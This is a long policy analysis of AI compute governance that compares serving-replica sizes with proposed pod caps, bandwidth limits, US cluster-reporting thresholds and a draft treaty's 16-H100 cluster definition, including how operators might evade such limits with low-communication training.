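Huawei does not appear to have published a serving layout for either machine. It argues generally for larger machines on the grounds that future models will have more experts and longer inputs, and that a larger pool wastes fewer chips. More experts and longer inputs suggest larger replicas, but the argument about waste applies even if every replica stays small.

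Ascend SuperPoDs also train models. *SLAI T-Rex* (2026) covers post-training of the DeepSeek-V4 models on one, with updates to all of their parameters.

### 160 chips or 320

The decode replica of CloudMatrix-Infer has 160 chips if each package counts as one chip, or 320 if each die does. The table gives both counts for each layout.

| Layout | Decode replica, packages | Decode replica, dies | Serving instance, packages |
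|---|---|---|---|
| CloudMatrix-Infer test, R1 | 160 | 320 | 256 |
| xDeepServe test, attention and experts together | 144 | 288 | 144 |
| xDeepServe test, attention and experts apart | 384 | 768 | more than 384 |
| xDeepServe in production | 64 | 128 | 128 |
| vLLM's guide, V4-Pro | 16 | 32 | 32 |
| SGLang's guide, V4-Flash, phases apart | 8 | 16 | 16 |

Huawei's engineers use "NPU" for both a package and one of the two dies inside it. In CloudMatrix-Infer, a prefill replica has 16 NPUs, meaning packages. *ASAP* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a prefill replica of the same size as 32 NPUs in one place and 32 NPU dies in another. Liu and colleagues define an NPU as a package of two dies but later refer to nodes with 16 NPUs, although a node has only eight packages. The xDeepServe paper also refers to 288 expert NPUs, meaning dies.

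Software for this hardware treats each die as a separate device. SGLang users are instructed to set the parallel size to twice the number of cards, and in vLLM's guide a server with eight packages appears as 16 devices. EP256 therefore means 256 dies on this hardware but 256 whole GPUs on H800s, which can mislead anyone comparing the two. Huawei reports that sending tokens to their experts takes 152 microseconds with EP256 on its machine and 194 microseconds on H800s, but the Huawei group has 128 packages and the H800 group has 256.

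A 200-chip limit would allow CloudMatrix-Infer's decode replica if inspectors counted packages, but forbid it if they counted dies. Counted in dies, xDeepServe's production replica would just fit into the 128-chip pod that Scher and Thiergart use as an example; counted in packages, it would fill half the pod. Setting the limit by computing speed avoids this ambiguity. In 8-bit arithmetic, CloudMatrix-Infer's decode replica is equivalent to about 121 H100s under either count.

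### What weaker chips change

Counting packages consistently would still treat Huawei's chips and Nvidia's newest ones very differently. With prompts of about 2,000 tokens, CloudMatrix-Infer generated 2,360 tokens per second per package, while SGLang generated 7,583 per GPU on the GB200 rack. The number of Ascend packages needed to match SGLang's 48-GPU decode group is therefore

48 × 7,583 / 2,360 ≈ 154

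This is almost exactly the size of Huawei's decode replica. The comparison is rough, because the two systems may have served users at different speeds. But it suggests that a limit of 100 packages could allow one of these replicas and forbid the other, even though both do about the same amount of work.

Weaker chips do not always require larger replicas, since an operator can split the same traffic among several small ones. Ant Group does this with H20s, whose arithmetic is far slower than the Ascend's. But the Ascend's ratio of arithmetic speed to memory speed is closer to that of the H800, which gains more from large batches than the H20 does.

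However, having less memory per chip raises the minimum number of chips needed to run a model. V4-Pro can run on four GB300s, and matching their memory would take nine Ascend packages, or 16 when rounded up to whole servers.

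## Proposals that cap the number of tightly connected chips

The main proposals for capping the number of tightly connected chips date from 2024, before DeepSeek described its 320-GPU decode unit that December. At the time, little public information existed about how large a serving replica could be.

### The fixed set

Gabriel Kulp and colleagues at RAND, a US research organisation, came up with the idea of a pod with fast links inside and slow links to the outside. They called it a "fixed set".

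*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes how hardware could enforce such a cap. Each chip would be allowed to connect only to the other chips in its pod. A root of trust, a protected component that the rest of the system relies on for security checks, would help detect extra chips or altered firmware, and the affected chips would stop working. The report also describes a more flexible version, in which each chip has a cryptographic identity and checks the identity of any other chip before exchanging data with it. A regulator could then raise or lower the number of chips allowed in a group. That would suit serving better, because models differ in how many chips they need, but an attacker could also try to raise the cap.

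O'Gara and colleagues leave the pod size and outside bandwidth as open research questions. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) mentions an earlier idea of limiting bandwidth outside the pod to less than 1 GB/s. That idea came from a request for comment by the US Bureau of Industry and Security, the agency that runs export controls. *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips*, a proposal for stricter US controls on less secure chips, lists fixed sets among the features that could help a chip earn a security certificate.

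According to O'Gara and colleagues, an attacker could get around such a limit by compromising only a few devices and using them to pass averaged gradients between pods. Data could also leave a chip through its connection to the server's CPU, though more slowly than through its links to other chips. Large clusters regularly need replacements for broken chips, so a fixed set has to accept new chips without becoming easy to enlarge.

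### A pod of 128 chips

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, by Scher and Thiergart, proposes building the limit into special networking equipment instead of the chips, so that it could apply to chips already in use. The equipment would have a physical switch with two speed settings, for example 1 megabit per second (Mb/s) and 400 gigabits per second. Inspectors and security cameras would check the equipment and the switch's position. This would not require access to the operator's code, weights or data.

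The 128-chip pod size comes from a training run. Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B on 16,000 H100s, according to *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), and for most of the training each copy of the model occupied 128 of them. Scher and Thiergart adopt that number because they want a pod that is large enough for efficient serving but not much larger. They estimate that about ten chips could hold some of the best models of the time, and that serving might gain efficiency up to around 128 chips. They also note that little public data existed on large serving clusters, and they call their figures illustrative.

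The bandwidth limit relies on the difference between gradient traffic in training and token traffic in serving. At two bytes per gradient, a pod that trains one copy of Llama 3.1 405B has to exchange about 812 GB in each direction at every step. Each step took 6.2 seconds:

812 GB / 6.2 s ≈ 131 GB/s in each direction

A serving pod only has to exchange text with the outside. The model's vocabulary has 128,000 tokens, so 17 bits are enough to identify one. Meta reported a prefill speed of about 5,000 tokens per second on 16 GPUs, which would be 40,000 on 128:

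40,000 tokens/s × 17 bits / 8 ≈ 85,000 bytes/s = 85 KB/s

Generating text is slower than reading it and would need only 17 KB/s. By this estimate, gradients need about 1.5 million times as much bandwidth as tokens.

### Allowing for low-communication training

An operator trying to evade the limit would use a training method that needs less communication between pods, such as DiLoCo. Each pod trains its own copy of the model for many steps without contacting the others, and then the pods exchange only the accumulated changes to the weights. Scher and Thiergart cite an experiment in which copies of a 150-million-parameter model trained separately for 500 steps at a time and performed about as well as with standard training. With 1.1 billion parameters, the results were slightly worse with 125 steps between exchanges and worse again with 500. Another method compressed gradients 117-fold during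 fine-tuning without hurting performance.

From these results they assume that an evader could send 100 times less data per exchange and make exchanges 100 times less often:

8.12 GB / 620 s ≈ 13.1 MB/s in each direction

The suggested limit of 1 Mb/s, or 125 KB/s, lies between this figure and the 85 KB/s for serving. At that speed, sending 8.12 GB would take about 18 hours instead of 620 seconds, so the training run would take roughly 105 times as long.

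The assumed 10,000-fold saving could be too high, because the experiments used small models and the savings from the two methods may not fully multiply. It could also be too low, because low-communication training has advanced since 2024. Ansari reports that start-ups have trained models with up to 10 billion parameters across continents at ordinary internet speeds. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) doubts the long-term value of interconnect caps for this reason. The earlier idea of allowing up to 1 GB/s would have been far too permissive, since that is 76 times the bandwidth of the low-communication run in the calculation.

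The limit would also slow a run in which the pods act as successive pipeline stages. Scher and Thiergart consider a hypothetical run in which 128 pods train a very deep model that represents each token with 5,000 16-bit numbers. Under the limit, 12.5 tokens per second could pass from one pod to the next. Even with 100-fold compression, the run would process 1,250 tokens per second, about 2,000 times fewer than Meta's run.

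A permanent limit of 1 Mb/s would make the pods useless for serving too, because loading the Llama model would take about 75 days. The switch therefore has to open occasionally, for example once every 48 hours, to load the weights, which would take about 16 seconds at 400 Gb/s. A cheater could use the same opening to exchange gradients, but Meta's run would have completed almost 28,000 steps in 48 hours, far more than the 500 between exchanges in the DiLoCo experiments.

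### A test on four GPUs

For *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification*, Sarbakysh and Moskvin (2026) built a simple version of the mechanism under Scher's supervision. They connected two Microsoft Azure nodes, each with two 80 GB A100 GPUs, by 100-gigabit Ethernet. Software on each node recorded how much data passed between them.

For training, they fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B and a small mixture-of-experts model on all four GPUs. Traffic between the nodes averaged 2 to 3 GB/s. Their training method divides the weights between the nodes and collects them again in every forward pass, so it sends more data than exchanging only gradients would.

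Serving produced much less traffic. Generating text with Llama 2 70B used about 10 KB/s. Image generation peaked at about 700 KB/s with one request every two seconds, and video generation used less because each clip takes so long to compute. Based on these results, the paper suggests a limit of 1 MB/s for this particular cluster.

They then trained Llama 3.1 8B with DiLoCo, with the two nodes exchanging updates every 500 steps. Total traffic fell from more than 10 TB to about 100 GB, but each exchange caused a spike of 150 to 200 MB/s, which set off an alarm with a threshold of 1 MB/s.

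A more careful evader might have avoided setting off that alarm. Sending 10 TB at 2 GB/s takes about 5,000 seconds. If the DiLoCo run also took that long, its traffic averaged 20 MB/s. Compressing the updates 100-fold and spreading them evenly over time would reduce this to 0.2 MB/s, well below the alarm level. A frontier model would be harder to hide, because a model with 50 times as many weights has 50 times as much data to exchange. Sarbakysh and Moskvin describe their DiLoCo run as a naive attempt to get around the limit and call for tougher tests.

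They also say the prototype is far from a real deployment. The operator controls the software that reports the traffic and could easily falsify the results. They did not test reinforcement learning or LoRA, which trains only a small fraction of the weights, and they left out optimisations such as KV caching.

The experiment supports the claim that separate replicas hardly need to communicate. It did not test a replica spread over several nodes, which is its most important gap for large serving units. Llama 2 70B takes up 140 GB at two bytes per weight, and each node had 160 GB, so the whole replica stayed on one node and only requests and answers had to cross the network.

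Such a replica can produce as much traffic between nodes as training does. DeepSeek-V3 represents each token by 7,168 numbers, which travel to each expert at one byte each and return at two. With eight routed experts in each of 58 layers, one generated token requires

7,168 × 3 bytes × 8 × 58 ≈ 10 MB

of traffic. In DeepSeek's production service, a decode node generated about 14,800 tokens per second, and about 94 percent of the expert traffic would have left the node. That comes to roughly 139 GB/s per node, slightly more than the 131 GB/s of gradients in the Llama calculation. An alarm between the nodes of this decode unit would have gone off constantly, although the unit was only answering users.

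### Which serving layouts exceed 128 chips

The cap therefore has to allow enough chips for a whole replica, which sometimes takes more than 128. The table compares the cap with the layouts from the previous sections, counting Huawei's chips by package.

| Layout | Decode replica | Serving instance | Within a 128-chip pod? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei xDeepServe test, attention and experts apart | 384 | more than 384 | No |
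| DeepSeek, December 2024 | 320 | at least 352 | No |
| Huawei CloudMatrix-Infer test | 160 | 256 | No |
| DeepSeek, February 2025 | 144 | at least 176, about 250 in balance | No |
| Huawei xDeepServe test, attention and experts together | 144 | 144 | No |
| Huawei xDeepServe in production | 64 | 128 | Yes, exactly |
| SGLang test on H100s | 72 | 104 | Yes |
| SGLang on a GB300 rack | 32 | 72 | Yes |
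| Google's PaLM test | 64 | 64 | Yes |
| Ant Group in production | 16 | 32 | Yes |

Five of the ten exceed the cap, and all five still do if only the decode replica counts. However, three of the five are Huawei tests, and Huawei's example of a production deployment fits within the cap. DeepSeek's service in early 2025 is the clearest case of a public service that would have exceeded it. There may be others, since Nvidia refers to DeepSeek-V4 deployments with more than 100 GPUs and the largest American laboratories don't publish their layouts.

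Most of the newer layouts are well under the proposed caps. A cap of 128 chips would have disrupted DeepSeek's service in 2025, but it would hardly affect a company that serves V4-Pro on GB300 racks with the configurations published in 2026.

### Where the boundary has to run

A regulator might try to reduce the pod size needed for serving by drawing the boundary around each decode replica and leaving the prefill units outside. DeepSeek's 144-GPU unit would then need a pod of 144 instead of about 250, but each prompt's KV cache would have to cross the slow link. At 125 KB/s, DeepSeek-V3's 560 MB cache for an 8,000-token prompt would take 75 minutes to arrive, and the user would wait that long for the second word of the answer.

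Raising the limit enough to let caches through would defeat its purpose. One of DeepSeek's 32-GPU prefill units took in about 295,000 tokens per second, including those with stored caches. At 70 KB per token, it had to pass on

295,000 × 70 KB ≈ 20.6 GB/s

to the decode side. That is almost 1,600 times the 13.1 MB/s that low-communication training would need. Even if a newer model's cache were a tenth of the size, the link would still have to be more than 150 times as fast as such a training run requires. Every prefill and decode unit that exchanges caches therefore has to be inside the same boundary.

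The disks on which DeepSeek stored caches, which covered 56 percent of its input tokens, would also have to be inside the pod. Otherwise a single prefill unit would need to read about 11.6 GB/s from outside it. The router would have to send a returning user to the pod that holds the earlier conversation, because any other pod would have to process the whole history again.

An operator whose router can pair any prefill unit with any decode unit would have to restrict pairing to units in the same pod. DeepSeek, for example, would have to divide its fleet of about 1,800 GPUs into groups that never share caches. Each group would need enough prefill and decode capacity for its own traffic, and a group with spare capacity could not take over another group's half-finished requests.

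Existing hardware doesn't divide neatly into groups of 128. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* explains that an NVL72 rack has a separate network for internet traffic and stored weights. An operator could turn one rack into a pod by slowing that network down and disconnecting any other links to neighbouring racks. Two racks have 144 GPUs, so a cap of 128 would limit anyone who uses whole racks to a single rack of 72. Google could make a pod of exactly 128 TPUs from two 64-TPU cubes, but software controls the mirrors that separate them from other cubes. On Huawei's CloudMatrix 384, a 128-chip cap would require splitting the machine's fast network.

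### How much has to cross the boundary

The outside limit also has to be higher than Scher and Thiergart suggested, because newer systems process tokens much faster than the one they used for their estimate. Sarbakysh and Moskvin assume that a GPU can handle up to about 10,000 tokens per second with DeepSeek-R1 and that each token takes two bytes. For a group of 72 GPUs, this gives

10,000 × 72 × 2 bytes ≈ 1.4 MB/s

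which is about eleven times the 125 KB/s suggested in 2024. It is also more than the 1 MB/s limit in their own experiment, and slightly more than the upper end of the 1 to 10 Mb/s that they recommend as a default. They set the 1 MB/s limit for four older GPUs, so this isn't a contradiction, but it does mean that the default would already be tight for a single rack.

DeepSeek's production figures give a similar result. A balanced instance of about 250 GPUs took in around 964,000 tokens per second and generated about 266,000. At 17 bits per token, that traffic would be about 2 MB/s in and 0.57 MB/s out. CloudMatrix-Infer, with 256 packages, would need about 1.2 MB/s in and 0.66 MB/s out.

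Raising the bandwidth limit makes cheating easier. In the low-communication version of the Llama run, a limit of 125 KB/s would slow training about 105-fold, a limit of 1.4 MB/s about ninefold, and a limit of 2 MB/s between six- and sevenfold. A patient government might accept a ninefold slowdown, but it would have to keep the run secret for nine times as long.

Images are harder to accommodate than text. The prototype's 700 KB/s came from at most four A100s. If traffic grew in proportion to the number of GPUs, a 72-GPU pod would reach peaks of at least 12.6 MB/s, almost as much as the 13.1 MB/s of low-communication training. On this estimate, a busy pod that generates images would need a different rule, although Sarbakysh and Moskvin present their multimodal results as reassuring. Scher and Thiergart suggest that many pods could handle only text, while those that handle larger data would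 be supervised more closely.

Ansari adds that nobody has worked out which bandwidth limits would block frontier training but still permit legitimate high-performance computing. The calculations so far concern serving, and a weather simulation on the same chips may have very different requirements.

### Compressing the tokens

Supporters of the cap can reply that 17 bits per token is wasteful. Scher and Thiergart expect operators could compress text to less than one bit per token. At one bit, DeepSeek's balanced instance would need about 120 KB/s for incoming text, just under the original limit of 125 KB/s. One bit per token may be optimistic for new text, but much of what reaches a chatbot or coding agent repeats earlier parts of the same conversation, and the pod could store those parts instead of receiving them again.

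The compression the rule needs depends on the size of the pod, because token traffic grows with the number of chips, while each pod exchanges one full set of gradients whatever its size. The table uses the prototype report's assumptions of 10,000 tokens per second per GPU and a 671-billion-parameter model that takes 10 seconds per training step. The low-communication columns apply the 10,000-fold saving from the Llama example. The last three columns give training traffic as a multiple of token traffic, per direction.

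| Chips in the pod | Token traffic at two bytes per token | Ordinary training | Low-communication training | Low-communication training, tokens at one bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 72 | 1.4 MB/s | 93,000 | 9 | 149 |
| 128 | 2.6 MB/s | 52,000 | 5 | 84 |
| 352 | 7.0 MB/s | 19,000 | 1.9 | 30 |
| 512 | 10.2 MB/s | 13,000 | 1.3 | 21 |

The rule works against ordinary training at any of these pod sizes. Even if a 512-chip pod had a generous bandwidth allowance for tokens, gradients would need thousands of times more. Low-communication training is harder to restrict, because in the larger pods it needs little more bandwidth than serving does if tokens are sent uncompressed. If each token is compressed to one bit, a limit just above the serving traffic would slow such a run about 30-fold in a 352-chip pod.

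Larger models should widen the gap, because they have more gradients to exchange and usually process fewer tokens per chip. Better low-communication training methods would narrow it.

Setting separate limits for incoming and outgoing traffic would also help. A pod that takes part in training has to send updates as well as receive them, while most serving pods receive far more than they send. The 60-GPU instance that SemiAnalysis tested on the GB300 rack processed about 409,000 tokens per second, of which about one in nine was output. At 17 bits per token, that output came to less than 100 KB/s. The original limit could therefore still apply to outgoing traffic even if the limit on incoming traffic were much higher. Services with long answers would benefit less. Without compression, DeepSeek's balanced instance would have had to send data at more than four times the original limit.

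### Larger pods or smaller replicas

A regulator could allow pods of about 400 chips, which would hold every documented instance except Huawei's test on its whole machine. But a larger pod can also do more training without sending anything across its boundary, and no bandwidth limit can prevent that.

The alternative is to keep the cap at 128 chips and expect operators to adapt. DeepSeek could probably have served V3 under that cap. Its traffic needed about 42 percent of the nodes for prefill and 58 percent for decode, which in a pod of 16 nodes, or 128 GPUs, is about 7 nodes for prefill and 9 for decode. SGLang has run the model with a decode unit of 9 nodes, or 72 GPUs. The remaining 56 GPUs could form two prefill units, one of 32 GPUs with 9 experts on each GPU and one of 24 with 12 on each.

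The loss in efficiency might be modest, since SGLang's 72-GPU decode unit came within 7 percent of DeepSeek's 128-GPU test, though that result relied partly on simulation. The rigid boundaries between pods would probably reduce efficiency too, because an operator could no longer move chips across them when the balance of prompts and answers changes.

For closed models, outsiders can't estimate the loss. Sarbakysh and Moskvin would let an operator negotiate a higher bandwidth limit by showing that serving its models requires unusually heavy communication. A similar procedure could apply to the limit on pod size, but the operator would have to show inspectors how it divides its models across chips.

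## Cluster definitions in law and in draft treaties

A pod cap would restrict how operators connect their chips. Governments and treaty drafters have also used cluster size to decide whose hardware they need to know about. The thresholds in the two most developed definitions differ by a factor of thousands, and a large cluster is not proof of training under either one.

### The US reporting line

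President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 in October 2023, and President Trump revoked it in January 2025. The order's text in the Federal Register (2023) made a cluster reportable if its machines were in a single data centre, were "transitively connected by data center networking of over 100 Gbit/s", and had a theoretical maximum capacity of 10^20 integer or floating-point operations per second "for training AI". These terms applied until the Commerce Department wrote its own.

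Anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a cluster that crossed the threshold had to report its existence, location and computing power to the government. The words "for training AI" described the capacity to measure rather than the cluster's actual use, so a company that only served users also had to report. Ansari sees the order as evidence that governments can administer such reporting, but adds that none of the US, the EU or the UK has built an independent technical way to check the computing figures that companies report.

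The order also used the same cluster terms in a rule about foreign customers of US cloud companies. Until the Commerce Department decided otherwise, a model counted as potentially useful for malicious cyber activity if training it took more than 10^26 operations and was done on such a cluster. The test applied to a known training run, so cluster size was not used as evidence of training.

In September 2024 the department's Bureau of Industry and Security proposed a permanent rule (Federal Register, 2024). It kept the figure of 10^20 but raised the connection-speed threshold to 300 Gbit/s and dropped the requirement that a cluster be in a single data centre, so sites in different cities could count as one cluster if fast enough links joined them. Under the proposal, a multiplication followed by an addition counts as two operations, and speeds must exclude sparsity, a feature that lets some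 chips skip zeros and doubles their advertised speed.

Companies above the threshold would have had to notify the bureau every quarter, including about clusters they planned to acquire in the next six months. The bureau would then have sent them questions, which they would have had 30 days to answer. The questions had to cover any training of powerful general-purpose models, who held the weights, and the results of safety tests. A company that only served users would still have had to answer the questions about training, but could have said it did none. The bureau estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded its thresholds for models and clusters.

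The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024) appears never to have got past the proposal stage. Comments closed on 11 October 2024, and the order behind the rule was revoked three months later. A U.S. Senate bill from the same period, S.5616, also used 10^20 operations to define a "covered data center", but it lapsed when that Congress ended.

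No US law in force in late 2026 appears to define an AI cluster by the speed of its chips or links. The EU's AI Act and California's SB 53 instead set thresholds by the computation used to train a model. Newer US measures on data centres set theirs by electrical power. The White House's July 2025 order, *Accelerating Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure*, covers facilities with more than 100 megawatts of new load for AI and lists inference alongside training. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Nanette Barragán Moves AI Data Center Reporting From Voluntary to Mandatory* (2026), a House bill from November 2026 would require AI data centres above 50 megawatts to report their environmental footprint annually.

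### A draft treaty with a line at 16 H100s

The strictest definition is in a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a US organisation that wants governments to halt the development of superintelligent AI. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out the treaty, which the US and China would lead. No government has adopted it, and Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will does not yet exist.

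The draft defines a "covered chip cluster" as any set of AI chips with computing capacity or memory "greater than 16 H100-equivalents". Chips belong to the same cluster if they are in the same place, if the bandwidth between their servers adds up to more than 25 Gbit/s, or if a network lets them work on a task together. Any one of these is enough, whereas the US order required all of its conditions. Slowing the links between pods at one site would therefore not take the pods out of the definition, because chips in the same place count together regardless of bandwidth.

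Scher and colleagues list an NVL72 rack, a CloudMatrix 384 and 32 of Google's Trillium TPUs as examples of covered clusters. Three eight-GPU H100 servers in the same building are also covered, but two, with exactly 16 H100s, fall just outside the definition.

Crossing this threshold would have much heavier consequences than a reporting requirement. Each country would have 120 days to move its covered clusters into declared facilities and submit a register of their location, chips and connections. It would have to update the register every 90 days and get approval before moving any chips. Inspectors would monitor the clusters continuously to check that nobody used them for prohibited training. Large data centres could stay where they are and remain privately owned, but the owners of smaller clusters might have to move their chips into a larger facility and use them remotely.

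The draft presumes that unauthorised AI development is an attempt to build superintelligence if it breaks the treaty's training limits. This presumption isn't about hardware, and a covered cluster that serves an existing model doesn't break those limits.

The threshold is 16 H100s because very few individuals own that many and a lower threshold would be hard to enforce. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. Scher and colleagues think inspectors could easily find data centres with 100,000 chips and probably those with 10,000. They are unsure about 1,000 and expect the search to become quite difficult below 100.

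The memory limit was added later. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) explains that the original definition counted only computing speed. An evader could have trained a model on many small, unregistered groups of older chips with a lot of memory for their speed. For example, *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) models groups of 50 A100s. Each group is slightly slower than 16 H100s but has 4,000 GB of memory, well above the new limit of 1,280 GB. According to MIRI, the change nearly doubles the cost of such an operation and forces the evader to use five times as many groups.

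### How much hardware reaches 10^20

The US order's line is harder to convert into chips than the treaty's, because neither the order nor the proposed rule fixed a number format. Chips perform more operations per second when each number has fewer bits. The H100 does 989 trillion per second with 16-bit numbers and 1,979 trillion with 8-bit numbers. The number of systems needed to reach the line is

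10^20 / (chips per system × operations per second per chip)

The table uses the manufacturers' peak speeds without sparsity, and rounds up to whole systems.

| System | Chips in one system | Needed at 16 bits | Needed at 8 bits | Needed at 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 | 1 | 101,113 | 50,531 | no 4-bit speed listed |
| GB200 NVL72 rack | 72 | 556 | 278 | 139 |
| GB300 NVL72 rack | 72 | 556 | 278 | 93 |
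| CloudMatrix 384 | 384 packages | 347 | 174 | no 4-bit speed listed |
| Google Ironwood pod | 9,216 | 5 (4.7 before rounding) | 3 (2.4 before rounding) | no 4-bit speed listed |

A site with 100,000 H100s would fall just short of the threshold at 16 bits and reach almost twice the threshold at 8 bits. For GB300 racks, the choice of number format changes how many are needed by a factor of six. The 2023 order also did not exclude sparsity, and with it about 25,000 H100s would have been enough at 8 bits.

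Lawyers could have argued for either end of the range. "Theoretical maximum" suggests the fastest format a chip offers, while "for training AI" suggests a format that developers train in. Under the first reading, the number of chips needed to reach the threshold would fall as hardware improves. It takes about 50,500 H100s at 8 bits, but fewer than 6,700 GPUs, in 93 GB300 racks, at 4 bits.

The draft treaty largely avoids this problem by multiplying a chip's speed by the number of bits. A GB200 GPU does 2,500 trillion operations per second at 16 bits, 5,000 trillion at 8 and 10,000 trillion at 4, so the product is the same in all three formats and the GPU counts as about 2.5 H100-equivalents. This method works less well for the GB300, which is three times as fast at 4 bits as at 8. That GPU counts as 2.5 or 3.8 H100-equivalents depending on the format, and the draft does not specify which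 to use.

### Small replicas on a large site

A single replica is far below the 10^20 threshold in any of these formats. Huawei's test replica on all 384 packages of a CloudMatrix, the largest documented, reaches about 0.6 percent of the threshold at 8 bits. DeepSeek's original serving instance of 352 H800s reaches 0.7 percent. A whole GB300 rack reaches 1.1 percent at its 4-bit speed. DeepSeek's entire fleet for V3 and R1 peaked at 4.4 percent, and the cluster that trained V3 had 4.1 percent, so neither would have required a report.

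A large serving site can still exceed the threshold, because the definition adds up everything on a shared network. "Transitively connected" means that if server A has a fast link to server B, and B has one to C, all three belong to the same cluster, even if A never sends anything to C. Suppose an operator fills a hall with 93 GB300 racks and runs one serving instance in each. The racks normally share a fast network, which the operator uses to load weights and reassign chips between jobs. The hall therefore counts as one cluster and exceeds 10^20 at 4-bit precision, although the instances exchange no model data.

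An operator could have avoided reporting by dividing the hall into two networks joined only by slow links. This would hardly have affected serving, since each instance needs only a few megabytes per second for requests and answers, but it would have been much worse for a developer who wanted to train one model across the whole hall. The connection speed in the order could therefore have separated some serving sites from training sites, but only if the serving sites' operators had split their networks. Most would probably have preferred to file a report and keep the flexibility of a single network.

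The order also did not specify whether to measure the 100 Gbit/s per chip or per server. Each Ironwood chip has exactly 100 Gbit/s on the data-centre network, which is not "over" 100, while a server with four chips has 400. If the limit applies to each chip, every pod is a separate cluster with less than half of 10^20. If it applies to each server, three pods in one building together exceed 10^20 at 8-bit precision. The order referred to "machines", which makes the per-server reading more natural.

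### What a line at 16 H100s catches

At 16-bit precision, the US threshold was more than 6,000 times as high as the treaty's. The next table compares individual replicas with the treaty's threshold of 16 H100-equivalents or 1,280 GB, using 16-bit speeds.

| Replica | Chips | H100-equivalents by speed | Memory | Above the line? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek decode, February 2025 | 144 H800s | 144 | 11,520 GB | Yes |
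| Huawei xDeepServe decode, production | 64 Ascend packages | 49 | 8,192 GB | Yes |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro decode on a GB300 rack | 16 GPUs | 40 | 4,608 GB | Yes |
| Google's PaLM test | 64 TPU v4 chips | 18 | 2,048 GB | Yes |
| V4-Pro, smallest Ascend setup | 16 packages | 12 | 2,048 GB | By memory only |
| Ant Group decode, R1 | 16 H20s | 2.4 | 1,536 GB | By memory only |
| DeepSeek-V3 on two H100 nodes | 16 GPUs | 16 | 1,280 GB | No, exactly on it |
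| V4-Pro on one GB300 node | 4 GPUs | 10 | 1,152 GB | No |
| Qwen3.5 on Ironwood | 4 chips | 9 | 768 GB | No |

Almost every replica that spans more than one server exceeds the limit, except the pair of H100 nodes, which matches it exactly. The memory limit matters particularly for chips such as the H20. For example, Ant Group's decode replica has less than a sixth of the permitted speed but exceeds the memory limit.

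Using smaller replicas would not help an operator much in staying below the threshold, because the treaty counts all the chips in one place. Five GB300 GPUs in a building already have 1,440 GB of memory. A company could run V4-Pro on a single node of four and stay below the threshold, but if it added a second node in the same building, the treaty would cover both. In practice, the treaty would cover nearly every commercial service that runs a large model on its own hardware.

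Sarbakysh and Moskvin point out that training and serving both involve heavy communication among dozens or low hundreds of accelerators. A threshold of a few dozen H100-equivalents is therefore too low to distinguish between them. Inspectors can use it only to choose which sites to visit, and they then need other evidence. The draft treaty lets them measure power use and network traffic, require the operator to declare what the chips are doing, and rerun some of the declared work to check it. They could also limit bandwidth between chips, as in the pod proposals. If none of this gives enough assurance, the operator has to switch the chips off, even if they were only serving users.

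MIRI's *Summary* (May 2026) keeps the threshold at 16, but Scher and colleagues consider 8 a possible later step. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain advanced AI, warns that lowering the permitted cluster size would make tracking chips harder and more intrusive. A lower threshold would also leave very little room for unmonitored serving. If the memory limit fell in proportion, to 640 GB, no unmonitored cluster could hold DeepSeek-V3's weights, which take up 671 GB in their released format.

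## How much training a serving-sized cluster can do

Raising the pod cap from 128 chips to about 400 to fit modern serving instances would also allow more training inside each pod. Sarbakysh and Moskvin list such training among the drawbacks of interconnect limits, and a simple formula shows how much of it is possible:

training compute = chips × peak speed × utilisation × time

Peak speed is the number of operations one chip can perform per second, and utilisation is the share of that speed used for the model's arithmetic.

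The EU's AI Act sets a training threshold to compare the results with. According to the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 51*, the law presumes that a general-purpose model has high-impact capabilities, and therefore poses systemic risk, if its training used more than 10^25 operations in total. The threshold applies to models, not clusters, and the European Commission can change it. Bertuzzi (2026), in a comment for the news service MLex, called it outdated and wrote that tens of models would probably exceed it within months.

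### 128 H100s for 100 days

An H100 performs about 10^15 operations per second with 16-bit numbers, and 100 days have 8.64 million seconds. At 40 percent utilisation, a pod of 128 H100s therefore manages

128 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 8.64 × 10^6 ≈ 4.4 × 10^23

operations. That is about 4 percent of the EU's line, and the pod would need more than six years to reach it.

The figure of 40 percent comes from *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, which gives it as an example for training. It fits Meta's Llama 3.1 405B well. Engineers usually estimate six operations per parameter for each training token, two for the forward pass and four for the backward pass. Meta's 16,000 H100s processed 16 million tokens every 6.2 seconds, which comes to

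6 × 405 × 10^9 × 16 × 10^6 / 6.2 ≈ 6.3 × 10^18

operations per second, or 40 percent of their peak.

Training a mixture-of-experts model can use a much smaller share of the chips' capacity. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes an open-weight model from the company Reflection that has 501 billion parameters and uses 23.4 billion of them for each token. Reflection trained it on 23.8 trillion tokens in 21.9 days with 6,144 GB300 GPUs. By the same rule, counting only the parameters in use, that took about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, or 11.5 percent of what the GPUs could have done in that time at 16-bit speed. The rule leaves out some of the attention computation, so the true figure is somewhat higher, but 40 percent looks generous for a model of this kind.

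The table applies the formula to the clusters from earlier sections, with 16-bit peak speeds and 40 percent utilisation throughout.

| Cluster | Chips | Operations in 100 days | Time to reach 10^25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pod from the 2024 proposal | 128 H100s | 4.4 × 10^23 | 6.3 years |
| DeepSeek's decode unit | 144 H800s | 4.9 × 10^23 | 5.6 years |
| GB200 or GB300 NVL72 rack | 72 GPUs | 6.2 × 10^23 | 4.4 years |
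| CloudMatrix 384 | 384 packages | 1.0 × 10^24 | 2.7 years |
| Full Ironwood pod | 9,216 TPUs | 7.3 × 10^25 | 14 days |

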